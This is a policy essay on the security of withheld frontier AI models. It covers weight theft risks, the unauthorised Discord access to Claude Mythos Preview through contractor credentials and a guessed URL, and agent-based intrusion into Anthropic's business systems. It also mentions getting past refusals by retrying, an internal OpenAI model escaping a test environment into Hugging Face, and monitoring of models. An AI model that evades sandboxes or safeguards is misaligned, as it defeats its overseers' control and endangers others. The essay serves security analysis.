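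At most, someone recorded about two days of meetings in one room. The device's contents were encrypted, so the company could not simply play them back to find out what it had lost. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). But a microphone could still pick up executives discussing which model to hold back, where it runs and who may use it, which a thief would want to know before trying to steal the weights.

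Two days is much faster than Google's nineteen months, but this was a physical object behind a television in a room that people use. Copying a file over a network leaves no such object for anyone to find.

### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In the fourth case, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the government cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led, set AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic. The agents got in within twelve hours through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral then reported the flaws to Anthropic.

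The Washington Post reviewed Cathedral's report, which listed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the data its agents had reached. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) relays the newspaper's account. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen a limited set of internal information from IT, sales and human resources. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that this included some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents had not reached its source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

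The two companies disagree mostly about the significance of the intrusion. Cathedral thought it had implications for national security, and Anthropic said Cathedral exaggerated them. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral, a security startup, benefits from having a famous target, and Anthropic sells its products partly on trust.

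Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. That is a good result compared with Google's, but the statement doesn't show how much Anthropic would have caught without Cathedral's report. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

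Salary records and job offers are far less sensitive than model weights, but knowing what people earn and which posts are open makes it easier to bribe an employee or place a candidate in a job, two of the routes on RAND's list. The agents' speed also matters, because a human team can work for weeks on one company, while agents that need twelve hours can try many at little cost.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

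The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with the 2022 NovelAI break-in.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier model. LLaMA and Miqu were leaks, so they would fit a broader statement covering all models, but NovelAI would not. Its complaint to GitHub concerned the spread of the files and did not explain how they had got out. Still, nobody has suggested that NovelAI gave the model away, and the company came close to confirming the theft when it claimed the stolen files as its own. NovelAI's model was not a frontier model, and no state would have planned an operation to steal it.

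The narrower statement still seems to hold in December 2026. The recorder and Cathedral's agents both came after the report's cut-off, and the companies say neither involved weights. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor without permission did not copy it.

### What the silence is worth

One explanation for the lack of confirmed thefts is that companies guard frontier weights well. The intruders at OpenAI in 2023 and at Anthropic in 2026 did not reach the systems that hold the models, as one would expect if the companies keep those systems separate. The files are also large and hard to move. Nobody has posted a stolen frontier model online, though many people would love to do so for the fame.

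But neither intruder is publicly known to have tried to reach the weights, so these cases are a weak test of how well the weights were defended. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. Defences may have improved since, but attackers now have AI agents.

The other explanation is that a state has already taken weights and nobody has said so. The public would hear of such a theft only if the victim noticed it and somebody then disclosed it. The Ding case shows that a victim may be slow to notice. Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet even Google needed nineteen months and a stranger's tip to discover it. OpenAI's silence in 2023 shows that a company may not tell the public what it has noticed. A state that had stolen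 weights would probably also be more careful than Ding, who gave a presentation to investors.

Let p be the chance one gives, before looking at the public record, that someone has stolen frontier weights, and d the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If no theft has been reported, one should lower that estimate to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20%. If the victim would notice half of all thefts by a state and disclose a third of those, d is one in six, and the lack of reports lowers the estimate only to about 17%. For a thief who wants to post the weights online, d might be 95%, and the estimate would fall to about 1%.

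So the silence is good evidence that no hobbyist or activist has stolen a frontier model's weights, but very poor evidence that no intelligence agency has. Nothing in the silence or in these cases proves that any state has stolen weights, either.

States and rivals may also have had little reason to steal weights. A stolen model soon becomes outdated, while knowledge of how to build chips and train models lasts longer. Both Ding and the intruder at OpenAI took that kind of knowledge. This explanation is weakest for a model far ahead of everything on sale, because a thief who wants its abilities cannot buy a substitute.

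Such a theft would also be harder for outsiders to recognise. When Miqu appeared, enthusiasts compared its answers with those of models they knew and guessed within days that it came from Mistral. Nobody outside the developer has seen enough of a study-only model's answers to make that comparison. If a copy turned up under another name, probably only the developer would recognise it, and the developer would then have to decide whether to tell anyone.

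## Claude Mythos Preview and why a withheld model attracts thieves

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not make the model generally available. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in an online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. They reached it only through its interface, and there is no evidence that anyone took its weights. But the case shows how quickly outsiders try to get access to a model once its developer has called it too dangerous to release.

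### What Anthropic said the model could do

Anthropic held the model back mainly because it is skilled at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about a month of tests at the company. When a user asked for security flaws, the model found previously unknown ones in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. Spies and criminals value unknown flaws highly because the software's makers cannot fix a flaw they do not know about.

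The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had tried several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left the model working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

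Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these abilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. So a developer that trains a frontier model for another purpose, such as interpretability research, may end up with the same abilities in the weights file.

Outsiders could not check everything in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. The claims they could check mostly held up. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. The research organisation Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits. But the model could not reliably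 attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

### A withheld model with customers

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. These details come from the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and risks. It was the first system card Anthropic had written for a model it did not make generally available.

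Anthropic let selected organisations use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic reasoned that attackers and defenders can use the same skills, and that attackers might benefit first if developers released such models carelessly. A limited release would give defenders time to fix their software before other companies had similar models.

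Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use. In June the company added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Mythos Preview had paying partners, so it was not quite a model kept only for study. It brought in some income to offset the cost of guarding it, and far more people had access to it than a study-only model would allow. Partners could also use it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights presumably ran in more places than a research project would need.

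The system card mentions a helpful-only version of the model, which Anthropic used in some of its risk tests. That version came closer to being kept only for study, and a thief who could choose which weights to steal would gain more from it.

### How the group got in

The people who got in belonged to a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group located the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming conventions.

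They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. By then they had been using the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity tasks, reportedly because those might have given them away. They described their motive as curiosity.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment, and that it saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the intrusion from journalists. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, some of those models may have been closer to being kept only for study than Mythos Preview was.

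The group gained unauthorised access to the model but did not steal its weights, so Anthropic could end the access by cancelling a login. If the group had stolen the weights, it could have asked the model for exploits without anyone watching.

A study-only model could be exposed to this kind of intrusion even without a partner programme. The login came from a contractor that evaluates models, and a study-only model may well have outside evaluators too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups for testing, including government organisations. A developer that wants people to believe its safety claims can do without customers more easily than it can do without outside testers.

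David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies had probably had access, which made a breach almost inevitable. He also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. That is plausible, since a state's hackers are more capable than hobbyists, but it is only a guess about access to the model. A contractor's login would not have given anyone the weights.

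The publicity probably helped attract the group. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge", much like a hacking contest in which getting in counts as winning. Hobbyists who want that kind of win can stop once they have a screenshot, but stealing the weights is much harder and takes a stronger motive.

### What theft adds

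A thief gains whatever the stolen copy lets them do beyond what they could have done without it.

For a released model, the main alternative to stealing the weights is to open an account. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes it as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The hackers didn't need the weights for this, but Anthropic could watch their accounts and close them.

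Stealing the weights of a released model therefore lets the thief use it in secret and remove its safeguards. It also saves the usage fees, but these are a weak motive. One long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and the whole search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000. A thief who could not afford these fees could not afford the machines to run a stolen frontier model either. A competitor who wants the model's abilities for its own product can distil them from the model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this.

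None of these alternatives exists for a truly study-only model, because outsiders can't buy an account and rivals can't collect its answers to distil an imitation. An outsider can still steal the weights, access the model without permission, build an equal one, or wait for someone else to publish one.

Suppose an unrestricted copy of the best released model is worth 100 to a thief and a monitored account for it is worth 70. Stealing the released model then adds 30. If the developer also has a withheld model whose weights would be worth 130, stealing them adds 60, because the thief's best lawful alternative is still the account. But if the withheld model is no better than the released one, its weights are worth 100 and stealing them also adds 30.

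A model's appeal to a thief depends on how far ahead it is of everything the thief can get elsewhere. Keeping a model off the market doesn't by itself make it a better target, but a held-back frontier model may be the most attractive target a developer has because of that lead.

A withheld model may give thieves fewer opportunities, because a model without customers can run in one place with a short list of users. A developer that uses this advantage could make the model harder to steal than its products, even though it is a more tempting target. If the developer guards the model only as well as its products, or less well because it earns nothing, the model will be more tempting and no harder to steal.

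### Why a state would want the weights

Governments have the widest range of reasons to steal an unreleased model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article aimed at American policymakers, argues that unreleased models pose a greater risk to the United States than public ones. According to the article, China is likely to want them for its armed forces and cyber operations, to speed up AI research, and to save money and chips. The article advocates government help and offers no evidence of an actual theft. Most of these motives would apply to any state able to use a stolen model.

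The clearest motive for stealing Mythos Preview is its use in cyberattacks. In April it could find thousands of serious software flaws that hardly anyone had fixed. An intelligence agency with its own copy could have searched the same programs, probably found many of the same flaws, and used them before the patches arrived. The agency would also have good reason to avoid using a borrowed login, because each question would reveal to Anthropic which software it planned to attack.

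Two reports suggest that states are already putting AI to such uses. According to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covers a claim that China uses abilities distilled from American models in military applications. If either account is right, the demand exists, but both also suggest that a state can do a good deal without stealing weights.

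Defence is also a motive for theft. A government left out of a programme like Glasswing has to protect its power stations and ministries with weaker tools than the partners have, and it cannot count on being let in later. US export controls stopped access to the model's successor, Mythos 5, for a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company then restored access for a set of American organisations with the US government's approval. A state that fears being shut out by such a rule might steal a model mainly to find security flaws in its own software.

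A stolen model could help with AI research by writing code, running experiments and producing training data for the thief's next model. It would also be a better teacher for distillation than a model behind an interface. An interface usually returns only the finished answer, while someone with the weights can see the probability the model gave to every possible next word and can ask as many questions as their hardware allows. The Cipher Brief describes a strategy in which Chinese developers would steal a large model and then transfer its abilities to smaller, cheaper ones. They could sell those at prices the original developer could not match.

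The motive to steal a model gets stronger with each generation that does more AI research itself. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, which is the threshold in its safety policy. A stolen copy would probably have helped a rival laboratory about as much as the model helped Anthropic's own staff, which was noticeably but not decisively.

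The money saved on training probably matters least to a large state, because a few hundred million dollars is a modest sum in a defence budget. But a country under export controls has more trouble getting chips. If it steals a trained model, it needs chips only to run the model, which takes far fewer than training one.

A government could also test a stolen copy to learn how far ahead its rival is. It has no other reliable way to find this out when the model is secret. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about American companies' internal models than American leaders do.

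### Why a criminal might, and mostly would not

Criminals steal for money, and a weights file is awkward to turn into money.

Ransom is the most familiar method. A gang that locks a hospital's files can charge the hospital for access to them, but a developer has other copies of its weights, so the gang could only threaten to publish or sell them. Publishing a released model's weights would threaten the developer's income. A study-only model earns no income, but its developer may have said publicly that release would be dangerous, and would have trouble explaining its refusal to pay if the model leaked. Even if the developer paid, it could not verify the gang's promise to delete every copy.

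With resale, the difficulty is that the seller can sell the same file again the next day, and a buyer who knows this will pay less. The obvious buyers are governments and rival companies. Their lack of experience with a secret model is a smaller obstacle, because the seller can prove the weights are genuine by having the model solve a problem that no public model can solve. Companies outside the reach of American courts might still be interested, but a gang that approaches them also exposes itself to the intelligence agencies looking for the file.

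The third use is to break into other victims, but criminals have a cheaper option for that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download. For roughly $1,000 each, the model turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users into working exploits. A gang that can do this with a free model has little reason to attack one of the world's better-defended companies for a stronger one, unless the gang's targets are unusually well protected.

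Criminals therefore have a real motive, but a much weaker one than states do. The most worrying criminals are probably those who already have a state as a buyer, because its money and computers would solve most of their problems.

### Machines and skill

Running a stolen frontier model takes expensive chips, which the thief must own or rent from a cloud company that may ask questions. This rules out hobbyists and most gangs that want to use the model themselves, but not governments or large companies.

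The difficulty of running the model does not rule out thieves who want the file for some other purpose. Extortion, resale and publication require only a place to store a few terabytes. An activist who believes all models should be free could post the weights without ever running them.

The need for expertise excludes fewer people than it used to. A thief still has to know how to set up a very large model, but thousands of engineers do this routinely, and the model then supplies much of the skill. Anthropic's untrained engineers got their exploits by asking for them, and Carlini and colleagues used a simple setup that gave the model a short instruction and let it work alone. AISI's tests found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, so a skilled team would still get more out of a stolen copy than beginners would, which again favours states over small gangs.

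### Can a developer simply keep quiet?

A developer could avoid the sort of attention that Mythos Preview received by training a study-only model in secret, because thieves can't plan to steal a model they don't know exists.

Mythos Preview became known before Anthropic wanted publicity. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Fortune revealed the model's existence after details turned up in a publicly accessible database. Members of the Discord channel look for unreleased models as a hobby, and one should assume that intelligence agencies look for them too, with better sources. The intruder who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 could have learned the names of secret models there.

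Keeping a model secret works best against outsiders who have no source in the company, including most criminals and nearly all activists. It does nothing to stop employees and evaluators who work with the model, and little to stop a state that can read the company's messages or recruit one of its staff. It also fails if a thief breaks in to steal a released model and finds the secret model's larger file stored beside it.

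Keeping a withheld model's capabilities secret also has drawbacks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which is more than 240 pages long, showed potential thieves in some detail what they would gain. But it also showed governments and other developers what was coming, and gave outsiders something to criticise. A developer can reasonably publish a study-only model's test results without disclosing where the model runs or who can access it.

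### How fast the prize shrinks

A stolen model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally good one. The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best measure of how soon that happens. AISI and Epoch AI have both estimated this lag, using different tests.

| When measured | Abilities | Lag of the best open-weight models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
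| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The July figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the latest one from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both put the lag in cyber abilities at roughly half a year, somewhat longer than the lag in general ability. Because the tests differ, the figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

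Open-weight models also lack the protection that a closed model's interface provides. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. An open-weight model that catches up with a stolen one is therefore an almost complete substitute for it, and offers the same freedom from supervision that made the theft worthwhile.

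The lag between closed and open-weight models underestimates how long a withheld model stays valuable. It starts at a closed model's release, but the model exists before then. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. The lag is also an average over ordinary progress, while developers are most likely to withhold a model that jumps ahead. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat Mythos Preview's jump. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model from July 2026, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits.

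Competing products can reduce a stolen copy's value sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, and AISI says both models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. The two were not necessarily equal, and GPT-5.5 came with OpenAI's supervision. But its release improved the best account available to a thief, so a stolen copy would have offered less of an advantage. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

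If the lag is six and a half months, then with the six weeks of internal use added, an equally capable open-weight model appears eight months after the first use. A thief who needs one month to set up the stolen copy would get five months of advantage by copying the weights two months after the first use, and none by copying them after seven months. These numbers are illustrative, and a model further ahead of the field would give a longer advantage in both cases.

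A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would also become less valuable as defenders fix software flaws that it could otherwise exploit. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. A thief would therefore have had more time to exploit them than the number of discoveries suggests.

The decline therefore deters thieves who are slow or who plan to make their money gradually, such as a gang that hopes to sell copies over a year or two. Almost everyone also loses interest in old models, which matters when a developer decides how long to keep them. Old weights keep some value for specialists because they can reveal how a company designs its models, and a trick that defeats an old model's safeguards sometimes works on its successors. A competitor or an intelligence agency might want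 a copy for these reasons alone.

A fast operation against a new model can still be worthwhile, and a state that already has computers ready to run the model loses little time in setting up. A slow operation can also be worthwhile if the state's aim is access to the company rather than to a particular file. If a government spends a year placing an agent inside a developer, the model it first wanted will be out of date, but the agent may by then be able to copy the newest one.

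## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies require for models never released

Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. They wrote these policies mainly for products. A model that stays inside the company may get strong protection or no specific protection, depending on what it can do and whether anyone has tested its capabilities.

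### The models companies keep inside

Companies run many models that the public never uses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that argues for guarding them better, describes the main kinds.

Helpful-only models are common because testers need them. Testers can't measure how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers use a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, even if someone has to make it specially. Researchers give model organisms a fault on purpose, such as cheating at their tasks or deliberately doing badly in tests.

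To learn what a malicious user could get out of a model after release, some teams train it to be as dangerous as they can, for example by giving it more biological data. This matters most when the company plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then repeat the training.

The essay groups these models with versions that give trusted experts extra abilities. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Cyber, announced in April 2026, additional training in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 Cyber, which followed three weeks later, was mostly more willing to help with security work. Both went to vetted professionals rather than being kept only for study, but research variants can differ in the same way. A thief would get skills from GPT-5.4 Cyber that GPT-5.4 lacked, but GPT-5.5 Cyber would provide little more than GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals.

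Companies also build models for internal work, such as AI research or monitoring other models. These models may have access to the systems used to train their successors, so an attacker could do damage by tampering with one, even without copying it.

### Why nobody may test them

A company usually tests a model for dangerous abilities because it is about to release it. OpenAI's framework covers, for example, every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, any agent that substantially advances the frontier (even if only staff use it), and updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A large predictor built for microscope AI could easily match none of these examples, because it would be neither a product nor an agent. OpenAI may still choose to test a model during development if it forecasts a severe risk. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, decides unclear cases.

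Small variants are even easier to overlook. A team might retrain a released model for one safety experiment, use it for a few weeks and never mention it to the people who run formal evaluations. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. If a model is below High, versions that the company distils, retrains or quantises from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This exemption is sensible for weak models, but it covers less of OpenAI's work now that its main models have passed the High threshold.

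Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the report to include an internal model only if the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. Those risks must come from automated research or from misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its makers did not intend. An internal model with far more knowledge of biology than any public model would not qualify on that ground alone, and no model can qualify until someone has assessed it.

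### Anthropic's weight security since 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the controls each level required. The ASL scale is different from RAND's similarly named SL scale.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of the detail in its policy with a description of what the safeguards had to achieve. It also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, because those models were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

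Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, which remain on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), were more specific but not binding. No employee would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. Access would then expire. The security team would plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweep the offices for listening devices. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights, but interpretability work could continue if those tools offered white-box access.

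In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that its weapons scenario involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that defeats the model's refusals than through theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk.

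However, one employee could enable mass misuse by posting the weights online, as the LLaMA leak showed. Anthropic's explanation is more convincing for a frontier model, which few people could run. But it covers only mass misuse, and a spy who copies the weights for one government doesn't need to share them more widely. RAND's SL3 should stop disgruntled employees, so a company that meets the ASL-3 standard could still have weaker protection against a skilled one than SL3 requires.

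### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. In earlier versions, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic expects to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps this division.

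| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its advice on theft for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
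| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research and records of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and controls on every insider up to the chief executive |

In the second and third rows, Anthropic recommends security near SL4 but does not promise to reach it. It may well do more than it promises, and by April 2026 it had started the security research. The policy has another threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, but none specifically for hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

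Anthropic justifies the division by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused to build better protection while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Brundage also argues, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, that a company that sharply tightens security on its own slows its research and products, for instance because fewer employees can work with the weights.

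This argument is strongest for measures that slow a whole company. It is weaker for a handful of internal models, because protecting them would slow only the teams that use them. Anthropic also fears careless rivals, and such a rival could catch up by stealing poorly guarded weights from a careful company.

Anthropic does bind itself in one situation, the one in which a held-back model would be most worth stealing. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has or is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its advice to the industry, which includes security near SL4. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

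### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A High model needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, but most safeguards against misuse can wait until release. A Critical model needs both during development, even if OpenAI never releases it.

This rule is clearer for a study-only model than anything in Anthropic's policy. But the April 2025 text did not specify safeguards for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them.

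The framework is more detailed about security at the High level. It requires layered defences, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits, and it covers adversaries inside and outside the company. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2025) listed "proprietary and unreleased model weights" among the things it had invested in protecting. However, the framework does not use RAND's levels or name the attackers its controls should stop, so an outsider can't tell from it whether a research model would be safe from an intelligence agency.

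OpenAI's policy, like Anthropic's, allows changes in response to rivals. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company said it had paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original framework,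 mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. By November, both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is a product, so a Critical rating no longer means that a model is more dangerous than what OpenAI sells. A research model could be much better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra and still have the same rating.

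### The reviews added in November 2026

OpenAI introduced its latest rules partly in response to an incident involving a model it never meant to release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The main model involved was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

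In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. One reason is that these models may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes. A stolen copy might therefore refuse few harmful requests, even if the thief did nothing to modify it.

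When OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use, employees can use it for ordinary work, giving it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before the move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI monitors especially for attempts to send data out of the company.

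A study-only model might never face either review. If researchers examine it only inside the isolated environment, it stays in the research stage, where no review is required however capable it becomes. The isolation and monitoring still apply and would make some kinds of theft harder. But OpenAI designed them mainly to control what a model does, not to stop theft by an employee who has permission to handle the weights.

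A rule tied to training would cover more of these models, because it would apply whether or not anyone planned to release them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That requirement would not cover a model trained only to predict, which is what microscope AI calls for.

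OpenAI's separate document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies mainly to models the company has deployed externally.

Google DeepMind's policy, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, includes both capability thresholds and measures to secure model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from 2025, found thresholds in nine developers' policies and weight security measures in eleven. But a policy can have a section on weights without requiring anything extra for a model that stays inside the company.

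### From SL3 to SL4

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies' security is broadly at SL3. At that level, they might not stop even a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, which SL4 is meant to stop. The companies don't publish enough about their defences for outsiders to confirm the estimate. The essay cites Anthropic's mishaps in spring 2026, including the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, as signs that baseline security is low, although none exposed any weights.

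The gap varies by measure. By February 2026 Anthropic allowed only approved programs to run on some of its systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also capped how much data could leave in a given time (an egress limit), but enforced the cap through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware. This matters because an intruder who takes over the network may be able to change its settings remotely. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

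### Differential security

Raising a whole company to SL4 would take a long time, so the essay proposes starting with the internal models that need it most, an approach it calls "differential security". Any internal model that posed risks beyond those of the company's best public model would by default get protection strong enough to stop the attackers SL4 is designed for. The companies would commit to this jointly in their safety policies, which would partly answer Anthropic's worry about acting alone.

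To do this, a company first has to know which models it has. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included an inventory that grouped models by name, so research variants of Claude Opus 4.6 seem to come under the same heading as the released model, even if they behave quite differently.

An automated check of the whole inventory would then pick out the models that need full testing. The assessment would cover what a model can do, which internal systems it can reach, how it differs from the model it came from and what a thief might do with it. It would also consider what could happen if an attacker tampered with the model or if the model acted against the company. If AI systems do the sorting, the company has to guard against one model hiding problems with another.

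This would deal with two weaknesses in OpenAI's Critical rule, which doesn't cover dangerous models that nobody has tested or models that are more dangerous than the company's products but not clearly Critical.

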